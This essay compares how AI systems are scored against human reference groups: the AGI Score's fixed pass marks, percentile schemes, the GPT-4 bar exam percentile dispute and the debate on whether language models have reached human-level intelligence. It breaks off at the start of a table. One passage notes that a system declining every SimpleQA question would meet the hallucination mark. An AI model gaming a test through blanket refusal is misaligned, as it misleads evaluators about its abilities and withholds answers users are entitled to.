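# Scoring AI abilities against a well-educated adult or against population norms

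## Two ways to give a test score a meaning

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the range and level of ability of a human being. Researchers disagree about how to tell whether such a system exists and how close current systems are. Some proposals follow the method of intelligence testing. They list human mental abilities, test an AI system on each, and compare the results with people's. The comparison needs a human reference point, and two recent proposals choose different ones.

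Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give full marks to a system that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They set tasks for each ability, mostly with fixed pass marks, and add up the points a system earns to get an AGI Score from 0 to 100%.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) instead propose giving a large sample of adults the same tasks as the system and calculating the percentage of them it outperforms. The system gets a position in the distribution of human scores for each ability, with no pass mark.

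### What goes into the AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century of testing. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another and, to a lesser degree, on number puzzles. Psychologists use factor analysis, a statistical method, to explain many such correlations by a small number of underlying factors, which CHC theory arranges in three layers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, which has a general factor, g, at the top; broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, short-term memory and visual processing in the middle; and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning, at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence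 tests that clinicians give one to one now follow this scheme, explicitly or not. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though they also cite work on its limitations.

McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, counts 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six, among them smell, touch and bodily movement, and made their ten domains from the rest. They split McGrew's single ability of long-term storage and retrieval into two domains and combined his separate entries for processing speed and reaction time into one. Because each domain counts for 10% of the AGI Score, these choices give long-term memory a weight of 20% and speed of every kind 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they grant that other weightings could be reasonable.

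Inside a domain the points go to narrower abilities. Mathematical Ability, for instance, splits into arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, at 2% each. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General Knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and Writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematical Ability | 4% | 10% |
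| On-the-Spot Reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working Memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-Term Memory Storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-Term Memory Retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual Processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory Processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total is a plain sum, which is equivalent to the arithmetic mean of the ten domain results when each runs from 0 to 100%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a mean lets strength in one domain hide complete absence in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede this and give their own example, a system with 90% overall and nothing for Long-Term Memory Storage, which would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten domain results along with the total. The objection doesn't apply to a score of 100%, because a system can reach it only with full marks in every domain. The claim that a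 system is AGI therefore depends on what earns full marks in each domain.

Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, but their list differs. It includes attention, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition, and it leaves out response speed, which they treat as something to measure separately.

### One raw score, several results

Suppose a person answers 40 of the 50 questions on a test correctly. This raw score of 40 could be good or poor, depending on how hard the questions were. A tester can give it a meaning by comparing it with other people's scores or by looking at the tasks.

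To use other people, the tester first gives the test to a defined sample, the reference group, and records how their scores spread out. That distribution is the test's norms. EBSCO's *Norm-Referenced Testing* describes the end product as a chart for converting raw scores into derived ones. One derived score is the percentile rank, the percentage of the reference group that a result exceeds. Another is the standard score, the distance of a result from the group's mean, in units of the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the scores scatter:

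standard score = (raw score − group mean) ÷ group SD

Suppose a broad sample of adults averages 34 on this invented test, with an SD of 6. The score of 40 is 6 points, or one SD, above the mean, so the standard score is +1. If scores are normally distributed, about 84% of people score lower, which puts the person at the 84th percentile. On the IQ scale, which has a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, the same result is 115.

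Compared with university graduates, who average 43, again with an SD of 6, the same score of 40 gives a standard score of (40 − 43) ÷ 6 = −0.5. That is the 31st percentile, or 92.5 on the IQ scale.

A tester can interpret a score by looking at the tasks, without a distribution of other people's scores. She can treat the 50 questions as a sample of a larger body of tasks and take the score of 40 as an estimate that the person can do about 80% of them. Or she can choose a pass mark (called a cut score in the testing literature) and count any raw score at or above it as mastery of that body of tasks. With a pass mark of 42, the person fails, even though 84% of the adults did worse. A pass mark also discards information, because it treats a 41 the same as a 10 and a 42 the same as a perfect 50.

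A norm-referenced score shows where a test-taker stands relative to other people. A criterion-referenced score shows what share of a specified set of tasks the test-taker has mastered, or simply whether they count as having mastered it.

### Where the distinction comes from

The psychologist Robert Glaser popularized the phrase "criterion-referenced measurement" in a 1963 article in *American Psychologist*. James Popham, an early follower, recounts the background in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), written for the educators' association ASCD. During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews. The forces had a limited number of places, and ranking trainees against earlier ones was a straightforward way to select the highest scorers.

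After the war Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which students work through material in small steps and have to get each step right before they go on. Its designers revised the material until nearly everyone learned it, after which ranking students was no longer useful. Suppose such a class averages 47 out of 50 with an SD of 1. A student with 46 right is at the 16th percentile and a student with 48 right is at the 84th, though only two questions separate them and both plainly know the subject. Glaser wanted a score that showed a teacher what a student had learned. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (Dziuban and Vickery, 1973) describes his scheme, in which achievement runs along a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance and a test locates the student on it.

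In 1969 Popham and a colleague, T. R. Husek, published a paper on what this meant for people who build tests. Makers of norm-referenced tests want questions that spread people out, because they can't rank people without spread. Popham and Husek argued that a criterion-referenced score does not depend on spread, so a question that every student answers correctly after good teaching may still be a good question. They also remarked that nobody can tell the two sorts of test apart by looking at them. Popham later argued that "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe interpretations of scores, never tests. In his example, a school district builds a mathematics test to measure mastery of three skills and uses it for several years. Then, without changing the test, the district compiles tables of past results and starts comparing students with their predecessors.

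The founders did leave the meaning of "criterion" unclear. Popham's example was a spelling test with questions sampled from 250 hard words that a class has studied all year. The criterion could be the list of words, in which case a student who spells 90% of the sample correctly has mastered about 90% of the list. It could also be the 90% line at which the school calls a student proficient. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, found both ideas in Glaser's article, a specification of content and an absolute standard, and attributed the later disagreements to how much weight people gave each. Popham admits that he and Husek did not settle the matter either. He says most specialists took the criterion to be the body of tasks by the end of the 1970s, but in 2014 he was still complaining that colleagues had slipped back to treating it as a level. Usage remains broad.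 Ohio University's published definition of criterion-referenced testing includes both comparison with a cut score and estimates of how much of a domain someone commands.

Hendrycks and colleagues need both senses. They describe a body of tasks under each of their ten headings, and they use the level of a well-educated adult to decide when a system has done enough of them.

### The people behind a pass mark

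Somebody has to choose the 42, because the questions alone do not determine it. Even a criterion that looks very precise can cover questions of different difficulty. No More Marking's *Can criterion referencing work* gives the example of "can compare two fractions to identify which is larger", which covers both 3/7 against 5/7, where a glance is enough, and 5/7 against 8/11, which takes some work. According to No More Marking, examiners find it practically impossible to predict how difficult a question will be, or what mark on a new test should count as a pass. When New Zealand adopted a strongly criterion-referenced system, pass rates fell dramatically from one year to the next.

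For this reason, people who set pass marks usually have some idea of what candidates can do, from earlier results or experience. William Angoff, a specialist in score scales at the Educational Testing Service, argued, in No More Marking's paraphrase, that norms lie behind most criteria. On the invented test, with the distributions above, about one adult in ten and nearly six graduates in ten would reach 42. Whoever chose 42 therefore determined how hard the standard would be for each group, perhaps without knowing either figure.

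Angoff did not think this discredited either kind of score. In *Criterion-Referencing, Norm-Referencing, and the SAT* (1974) he defended reading results on the SAT, the American college admission test, in both ways at once. He compared the SAT scale with the inch, because people can attach their own experience to a measure's numbers only if the measure stays stable. The examiners who set grades for GCSEs and A-levels, the main school examinations in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, deliberately combine several sources of evidence about a year's candidates instead of using a single yardstick. Meadows, Cadwallader and colleagues (2025) call this attainment-referencing in *What do I have to do to get the grade*. They prefer it for these examinations even though it is hard to explain to pupils. They think criterion-referencing works better in theory than in practice, because language is not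 precise enough to define a criterion exactly.

Both kinds of score depend on people, but they give a reader different information. A percentile rank shows what share of people did worse, but not which tasks the person can do. A pass shows that someone has met a stated standard on stated tasks, and the reader needs other data to find out how many others could meet it.

The AGI Score is a good example because its content is defined by comparison with people. Hendrycks and colleagues define General Knowledge as knowledge "familiar to most well-educated people", or important enough that most of them have come across it. "Most" is a claim about a distribution, which can only be checked by testing well-educated people. But a system earns its points by solving the tasks, regardless of where its result would rank among people's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) blurs this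 distinction by describing the well-educated adult as a reference class "benchmarked against population norms". The phrase may come from the norms that psychologists have for many of the test batteries Hendrycks and colleagues adapted.

The DeepMind proposal depends instead on whether its tasks measure the intended ability. If a system outperforms 99% of a sample of people on a set of reasoning tasks, that result supports a conclusion about reasoning only if the tasks isolate reasoning. Psychologists call this construct validity, and Burnell and colleagues list it among the main sources of uncertainty in their profiles. A larger or more representative sample would not reduce that uncertainty.

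## Choosing whose performance earns the full mark

Shane Legg, who helped popularize the term AGI, described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), including Legg, note that this description leaves open which tasks and which people.

Whose performance should earn the full mark depends on what the score is for. Claiming that a system has the range of one person requires a standard that one person could meet. Forecasting which jobs a system could do requires knowing how well people in those jobs perform. For tracking change over time, keeping the same group from year to year matters more than who is in it.

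The same system can earn full marks against one group but not another. Suppose graduates average 0.6 SD above the adult population mean, with an SD of 0.9 on the same scale. A system that scores 1 SD above the population mean is at the 84th percentile of adults. Its standard score among graduates is (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.9 = 0.44, which is the 67th percentile. If full marks start at the group's median, this system earns them against either group. A weaker system, 0.4 SD above the population mean, is at the 66th percentile of adults but the 41st of graduates, so it earns full marks only against adults. If full marks start at the 90th percentile of graduates, the threshold is 0.6 + 1.28 × 0.9 = 1.75 SD above the population mean, and both systems and about 96% of adults score below it.

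### Ordinary adults and educated ones

The median adult is the least demanding reference point in common use. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a commentator's web page, defines AGI as performance at the level of an average (median) human. This standard fits the everyday sense of "human-level" and requires no decision about whose education counts. However, it sets a low bar in school subjects. Many adults have never studied calculus, for example, so a system could match the median adult in it while knowing very little.

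The same page reserves "superintelligence" for a machine at expert level in practically any field. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building such machines, defines full AGI at nearly the same level, as performing roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. One system could therefore be a superintelligence under the first definition but only AGI under the second.

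Burnell and colleagues propose adults with at least an upper secondary education as the comparison group, because real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people usually develop through schooling. This restriction would have little effect in the United States, where 9% of adults aged 25 and over had no high school diploma in 2022, according to census figures in *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024). Even if all of them scored below everyone else, leaving them out would move a system at the 84th percentile only to the 83rd. The effect would be larger in countries where fewer people finish school.

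Requiring a degree excludes many more people, since 37% of American adults in the same figures hold a bachelor's degree or higher. *Have We Reached AGI?* aims to compare chatbots with an average American, but it uses that 37% as a key benchmark for tasks that need advanced knowledge. These are different reference points, because most Americans don't have a bachelor's degree.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their standard on the range of abilities one well-educated adult might have. They count abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have and exclude the "superhuman aggregate" of everything such people know between them. They also say that their score does not directly predict automation. The well-educated standard suits a test that includes calculus and history, but it raises a problem about what one person can do, because someone who is typical on average is seldom typical in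 everything.

Suppose full marks in each of the ten domains went to anyone at or above the graduate median. One graduate in 1,024 would earn all ten if the abilities were unrelated, but they are related. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a single common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's test scores. If every pair of the ten abilities had a correlation of 0.5, that factor would account for 55%. With normally distributed scores, one graduate in eleven would then reach the median in all ten domains. This is because each score can be treated as a random draw for that ability minus one draw that all ten share, with all eleven draws independent and from the same distribution. Every score is above the median only when the shared draw is the lowest of the eleven, which has a one in eleven chance.

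On these assumptions, if a scorer wanted half of all graduates to earn 100%, each domain's threshold would have to be about 1.1 SD below the graduate mean, near the graduates' 14th percentile. A standard that a typical well-educated person could meet in every domain is therefore well below the typical graduate score in each.

### Adults who have the skill

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use percentiles, but they choose a new reference group for every task. They rate a system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks:

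| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans |

"Skilled" means the adults in the comparison have the ability being tested. For English writing, Morris and colleagues would compare a system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. This is sensible because outperforming people who can't do a task shows very little.

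It also makes the levels much harder to reach. Suppose one adult in ten can program. A system at the median of programmers outperforms half of them and presumably everyone who can't program, or 95% of all adults. Morris and colleagues would rate it Competent, but it would be Expert if the percentiles referred to adults in general. People who summarize the scheme sometimes drop the qualifier. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes the thresholds as the portion of "people" that a system outperforms. By that definition, if one adult in ten can program, a system is Expert once it outperforms the weakest programmer.

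It is harder to decide how much skill an adult needs to be included in the group. Adding everyone who once took a programming course would lower the median and raise the system's rank. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the scheme only partial credit for measurability, arguing that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. Morris and colleagues also leave open what share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably not 100%.

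Because the comparison group changes with the task, the levels don't describe the range of any one person. A Competent AGI would match the median programmer at programming and the median translator at translation, and so on through most cognitive tasks, which is more than any individual can do. That makes the scheme better suited to questions about work. Morris and colleagues also use it to compare other people's definitions. They place Legg's near Competent AGI and the one in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, near Exceptional AGI.

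### Professionals, the best human and everyone alive

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI experts and skilled forecasters in April and May 2026, defined AGI by job performance. An AGI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its economically useful non-physical tasks. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

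Such a standard suits forecasts about work, since an employer choosing between a system and a good accountant cares how accountants perform. The institute fixed the comparison at 2025 performance, which keeps the standard from rising as professionals themselves start using AI. But a single occupation where AI lags can keep the standard from being met, and checking it would require the distribution of performance in every occupation. The standard also includes a cost limit, which is unrelated to ability.

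The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, put the date at 2050. A footnote to the same post describes the forecast differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best lawyer in a country is much better than one at the 90th percentile, so the date forecast for one system can't be used for the other. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, had used another standard, which required an AGI to pass for human under determined questioning, against someone in the top 5% of people who could also consult experts.

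The best human is a sensible reference point for claims that a system has gone beyond what people can do. As a condition for general intelligence, it would exclude every human, because nobody is the best at everything. The best human performance is also hard to measure, because the best result depends on how many people took part. In a normal distribution, the best of 100 people is on average about 2.5 SD above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 SD above it. A developer who recruits 100 participants can therefore claim to have beaten the best human with a much lower score than one who recruits 10,000.

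Using everyone alive as the reference group would match the literal meaning of "human" and end arguments over whose education counts. But the group would include small children and people who cannot read the language of the test, and their low scores would reveal little about their reasoning. Scorers would also have to estimate the distribution of scores from existing samples, since nobody can test everyone.

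A scorer who only wants to track change can leave people out of the scale. Krakauer combined the results of 19 language models on five benchmarks into one number. He gave 0 to the weakest model, Llama 2 70B Chat from 2023, and 100 to the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview; GPT-4 got 58. The scores show how fast models improved relative to one another, but not how they compare with people. He calls the scale percentile-like, but a score of 50 means halfway between the weakest and the strongest model, so half the models need not score below it. If a stronger model were added, it would get the 100 and lower every older score above 0.

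### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A dispute over reference groups arose in 2023 about GPT-4, a model OpenAI has long since replaced. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 that March, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the American test for admission to legal practice, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Martínez (2023), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out which test takers GPT-4 had been compared with.

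The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which is half multiple choice and half written work. The organization that writes it doesn't publish percentiles. OpenAI's technical report gave sources for the percentiles on other exams but not for this one. Martínez found the most likely explanation in a footnote to a draft paper by the people who ran the simulated exam. They had used a percentile chart from a recent sitting, like those available online. The best-known charts were the ones Illinois used to publish for a very similar exam. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile, and GPT-4's reported score was 298.

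Most people who take the bar exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. On the Illinois chart for a July sitting, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile. July candidates also include repeaters, an estimated 23% nationally, who score 16 points lower than first-time takers on the multiple-choice half.

Martínez therefore estimated a distribution for first-time candidates. Their official mean on the multiple-choice half is 143.8. The examiners scale the written half to match, so he doubled the figure to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. Assuming that scores are normally distributed, he worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate. GPT-4 was at the 62nd percentile. To compare it with people who had qualified as lawyers, he removed all scores below 270, the most common pass mark, and GPT-4 dropped to the 45th percentile.

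| GPT-4's estimated percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of the last group on the whole exam, but his method gives about 45. A mean of 287.6 with 298 at the 62nd percentile implies a standard deviation of about 34, which puts roughly 30% of first-time candidates below 270. Without them, GPT-4 scored higher than (62 − 30) ÷ 70 of the remaining candidates, or a little over 45%.

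The lower two rows are estimates that assume a normal curve and treat New York as representative. The researchers who ran the simulated exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez also criticized the score itself. He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result but found that the grading of the written answers had departed from the official procedure.

None of that contributes to the fall from 90 to 45, because Martínez kept the score at 298 throughout. He told the New York State Bar Association, in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, that first-time candidates are the fairest comparison, or those who passed if the percentile should show how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer. February candidates are a poor choice for either purpose, because most of them are retaking the exam after failing it.

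### One human being as the standard

The AGI claim that has drawn most argument in 2026 rests on an easier comparison than any profession. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, argue that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Their reference point is the individual human being. No individual knows everything or masters every kind of task, so they think it unfair to demand this of a machine. Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, quotes Chen: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." (LLMs are large language models.)

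They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert tier, includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that the leading models meet the first two, and that the third is irrelevant because so few people meet it.

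If the comparison is with an ordinary person, olympiad medals are far more than enough, and the weak point in Chen and colleagues' case is breadth. They start by defining AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with an individual, and a better-educated one, but they rated GPT-5 far below that standard, partly because it could not store new long-term memories, which nearly everyone can do. They require full marks in every domain, whereas Chen and colleagues let evidence accumulate, so great strength in one domain can make up for a gap in another. Commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story saw a similar difficulty. He wrote that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do and then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as a bias towards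 humans.

Gary Marcus, a co-author of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, raises an objection that applies whichever reference group is used. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply he published in *Nature* with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, he argues that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that success on benchmarks is weak evidence of it. The three cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final classifications often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models answered confidently. Comparing only the models' final classifications with those of any group of people would miss that difference.

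Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, rejects the comparison between people and models. When a person behaves intelligently, he argues, we have no rival explanation to intelligence, but we do have one for a language model, because its designers built it to predict text statistically. Tim Maudlin made a related point in the Daily Nous discussion with the old example of a gigantic look-up table that stores a good answer to every input and understands none of them. Bergen, one of the four who wrote the comment, thinks we know much less than Vannacci supposes. Johnson reports him saying that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. If AGI means a range and level of ability, this dispute doesn't affect a system's score, only what we can conclude from the score about its mind.

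*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, faults the question because it sees human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. This is a fair objection to giving a single verdict.

### How exact "well-educated adult" has to be

No census has a category for well-educated adults. In the American figures for 2022, the phrase could cover the 47% of adults over 25 with any degree, including two-year associate degrees, the 37% with at least a bachelor's, or the 14% with an advanced degree. It also doesn't specify a country, an age or a subject. A historian and an engineer both qualify, but the engineer will probably do better at calculus and the historian on the Congress of Vienna, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as a sample question. Without a defined population, nobody can draw a sample or calculate a median, and a critic who thinks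 a pass mark is too high or too low has no data to cite.

One reply is that a definition needs only a familiar type of person. Chen and colleagues argue this way about general intelligence. They write that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries". The same goes for educated people. Everyone knows some, and knows that they can follow a novel, work out a bill and remember what a colleague told them yesterday. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which is below a well-educated adult however the phrase is defined, so a census definition would not have changed that finding.

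The reply works less well for close results. GPT-4's 298 on the bar exam was somewhat above the typical score of first-time candidates and somewhat below that of candidates who passed. Both groups consist almost entirely of well-educated adults, so the phrase "well-educated adult" isn't specific enough to determine whether 298 deserves full marks.

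## Setting pass marks for a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues include ten appendices in their paper, one per domain, that describe the tasks for each ability and in many cases name a test and the score that earns the points. A grader who follows them rarely has to decide who counts as a well-educated adult, because the pass marks already reflect that decision. But the marks don't follow a single rule, and they differ a great deal in origin and difficulty.

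### Three versions of the same adult

General Knowledge covers what most well-educated people know or have come across, so it can include facts that only a minority of them still remember.

On the fluency tests, such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute, a system instead earns the points if it performs "at or above the typical well-educated adult". The Speed tests use nearly the same pass mark, the average performance of a well-educated adult. If scores are spread evenly around the average, half of well-educated adults would fail any one of these tests.

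Hendrycks and colleagues give a third version in the limitations paragraph near the end of the paper, where they write that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, "rather than well-educated in the sense of having a college degree". This person is well above typical and may not have a degree.

Whether a well-educated adult would pass in calculus depends on how that adult is defined. Full marks require multivariate calculus, which most well-educated people have never studied. A typical graduate would therefore fail, but a highly proficient person who has mastered every subject would pass.

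The limitations paragraph makes the definition consistent, but if a well-educated adult is whoever passes all the tests, no pass mark can be too high or too low for such a person. The marks then determine the reference point, so they need some other justification.

### What earns the points

The appendices contain several kinds of mark. Adding up the weights of the abilities that use each kind gives the last column of this table:

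| Kind of mark | Examples | Share of the AGI Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed accuracy or error rate | Over 85% on PIQA (physical common sense); over 95% on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems); hallucinations under 5% on SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 26% |
| Exam grade | 5 out of 5 on Advanced Placement exams; 4 out of 6 on GRE writing | 9% |
| "Human-level" result | 86% on LogiQA 2.0 (logic); 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench (understanding other minds); error rates of 5.83% and 12.69% in transcribing speech | 8% |
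| Percentile band | Raven's matrices (visual patterns): nothing below the 50th percentile, 1% from the 50th, 2% from the 90th | 4% |
| Cut-off on a psychological test | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test; a Stroop effect under 90 milliseconds | 2% |
| Typical or average well-educated adult, with no figure | Uses for a pencil; reaction time | 15% |
| No figure of any kind | Reproducing a phone number after 48 hours; repeating a rhythm; drawing a diagram | 36% |

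The top row includes 4% for visual perception, although three of its five tasks have no numerical pass mark. Even on that generous count, such marks cover only 49% of the score. Most of the published tests that Hendrycks and colleagues name have fixed pass marks, but those tests cover about half of what the researchers set out to measure. In Long-Term Memory Storage, only one of the ten percentage points has a numerical pass mark, for recalling a list of 10 to 20 words after two days.

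Hendrycks and colleagues chose this deliberately. Their definition consists of tasks, and they expect graders to use the best tests available at the time, so the definition can outlive any particular dataset. They accept that different people could arrive at different totals. This works well where a person either does the task or doesn't, as with the phone number, but less well for a synthesized voice that has to sound "natural and not robotic", because two honest graders could disagree with no standard to settle it.

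A 5 on an Advanced Placement (AP) exam is sufficient for its points, provided the system passes checks that it hasn't memorized the answers. Reaching the marks on both FANToM and ToMBench is necessary but not sufficient for the 2% for theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. GPT-5 received the 2%, so the graders must have judged that it had done enough.

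Some pass marks are all-or-nothing, so a small improvement can raise the score more than a large one. The SimpleQA mark, a hallucination rate below 5%, is worth 4% with no partial credit. A system that cut its rate from 40% to 6% would gain nothing, but a further cut to just under 5% would earn as much as two branches of mathematics. A system that declined to answer every question would also meet the mark as written, because it would have no hallucinations.

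The two psychological cut-offs also have problems. In the Wisconsin test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told the rule, which changes without warning. Errors are unavoidable, because a wrong answer is the only sign of a change. Suppose the rule changes five times and every card separates the three possible rules. A perfect reasoner would average one error finding the first rule and 1.5 after each change, or 8.5 in all. A mark of "fewer than 15" therefore allows about six avoidable errors. That may be sensible, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain why they chose it.

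The Stroop effect is the extra time people need to name the colour of ink when the word spells another colour. It is a difference between two times, so it doesn't measure speed. A system that took ten seconds on every word would have a Stroop effect of zero and would meet the mark, which is supposed to test how quickly it names things.

### The people behind "human-level"

Hendrycks and colleagues label several marks "human-level". For three of them it is possible to find out which humans took the test.

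The 86% for logic matches a result in *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020), a set of 8,678 logic questions from China's civil service examination. Three postgraduate students answered 500 of the questions and averaged 86%. Unless all three scored the same, at least one scored below 86% and would have missed the mark set by their own results. Liu and colleagues also calculated a "ceiling" of 95% by counting a question as correct if any of the three got it right. If the students' errors had been unrelated, the ceiling would have been above 99%, so they tended to get the same questions wrong.

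The 86% pass mark applies to LogiQA 2.0, a later version of LogiQA that comes in two formats, according to *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026). In one, the test-taker chooses among four answers, so guessing gets about 25%. In the other, the test-taker decides whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so guessing gets about 50%. A score of 86% is therefore a different achievement in each format, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify which they mean.

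*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) took its 85.4% from 20 graduate students, each paid $15, who completed the Chinese version of the test "together". If that means they divided the 2,860 questions among themselves, each answered about 143, and 85.4% is not any one person's score. The students' score rises to 86.1% when the questions are grouped by ability instead of by task. A system that scored 85.7% both ways would therefore pass when averaged by task and fail when averaged by ability.

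The 87.5% figure is the least secure of the three. It comes from *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), which used the language model InstructGPT to generate conversations in which one character leaves for a while and misses part of the discussion. The test questions cover what that character knows or believes. The human results came from volunteer computer science graduate students, who solved 32 sets of questions in total. Since 87.5% is exactly 28 out of 32, it probably represents the sets they got right. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 72% to 95%.

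FANToM also has no single score. Kim and colleagues report results for six types of question, plus a stricter measure that gives credit only if a system answers several types correctly about the same piece of information. A model they trained on part of the dataset beat the human scores on individual question types but fell well short of them on the stricter measure. Whether a system has reached 87.5% can therefore depend on which result a grader uses.

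These students fit the phrase "well-educated adult" better than most groups would. But a few dozen university volunteers provide only an average, without a usable distribution of scores. These papers don't show how many graduates, let alone all adults, would reach 86% on the logic questions.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend rephrasing test questions, or writing similar ones, in case a developer has trained its system on the originals. This is good advice, but it weakens the link to the human result. If the new questions are slightly harder, a system has to be better than the students to reach their 86%. Testing bodies correct for this by equating, a statistical adjustment that keeps a pass mark equally demanding on each version of an exam. Equating requires results from people on both versions.

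### How hard the marks are

To compare how strict two pass marks are, a scorer has to express both as percentiles of the same population. Hendrycks and colleagues give enough information to do this for a few marks. They note that a 5 on an AP exam often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of test-takers or better. They give the Raven's bands as percentiles of "a human population" but don't identify it. The fluency and speed marks are set at the level of the average well-educated adult.

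The table below uses the earlier invented figures for graduates, an average 0.6 SD above the adult mean and an SD of 0.9. It assumes that the population for Raven's matrices is adults in general and that AP candidates are about as able as graduates:

| Mark | Percentile among graduates | Percentile among adults |
|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices, 1% | 25 | 50 |
| Fluency and speed | 50 | 73 |
| Raven's matrices, 2% | 78 | 90 |
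| 5 on an AP exam | 80 | 91 |

A graduate who is exactly average at everything would earn full marks for fluency and speed, half marks for Raven's matrices and nothing for the AP exams. Each domain counts for 10% of the AGI Score, so a point represents a much rarer performance in some domains than in others.

Both assumptions could be wrong. If the population for Raven's matrices were graduates, the top band would start at the 96th percentile of adults. The AP assumption probably makes the exams look too easy, because AP candidates are mostly school pupils who have just spent a year on the subject, while many graduates never took the course or have forgotten it. If only one graduate in ten could still match a typical group of AP chemistry candidates and the rest would do worse, the top fifth of the candidates' range would be the top 2% of graduates.

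GRE writing could be added to the table because the test's publisher releases percentiles, but those percentiles describe people applying to graduate school. Hendrycks and colleagues give no human distribution for the fixed accuracies, which decide more of the score than any other kind of number.

Nobody seems to have derived these pass marks from the scores of well-educated adults. Apart from a 1% limit on hallucinations in a reading test, every such mark is a multiple of five. Five different tests of visual reasoning, which include folding shapes, reading charts and telling the time from a clock face, all have a mark of 80%. A well-educated adult is very unlikely to score exactly 80% on all five. The marks may still be reasonable, but they look like judgments of what a competent system should score, made without data on how people score.

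### General Knowledge, point by point

The General Knowledge domain shows how a total comes together. It has five parts worth 2% each:

| Part | What earns 2% | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
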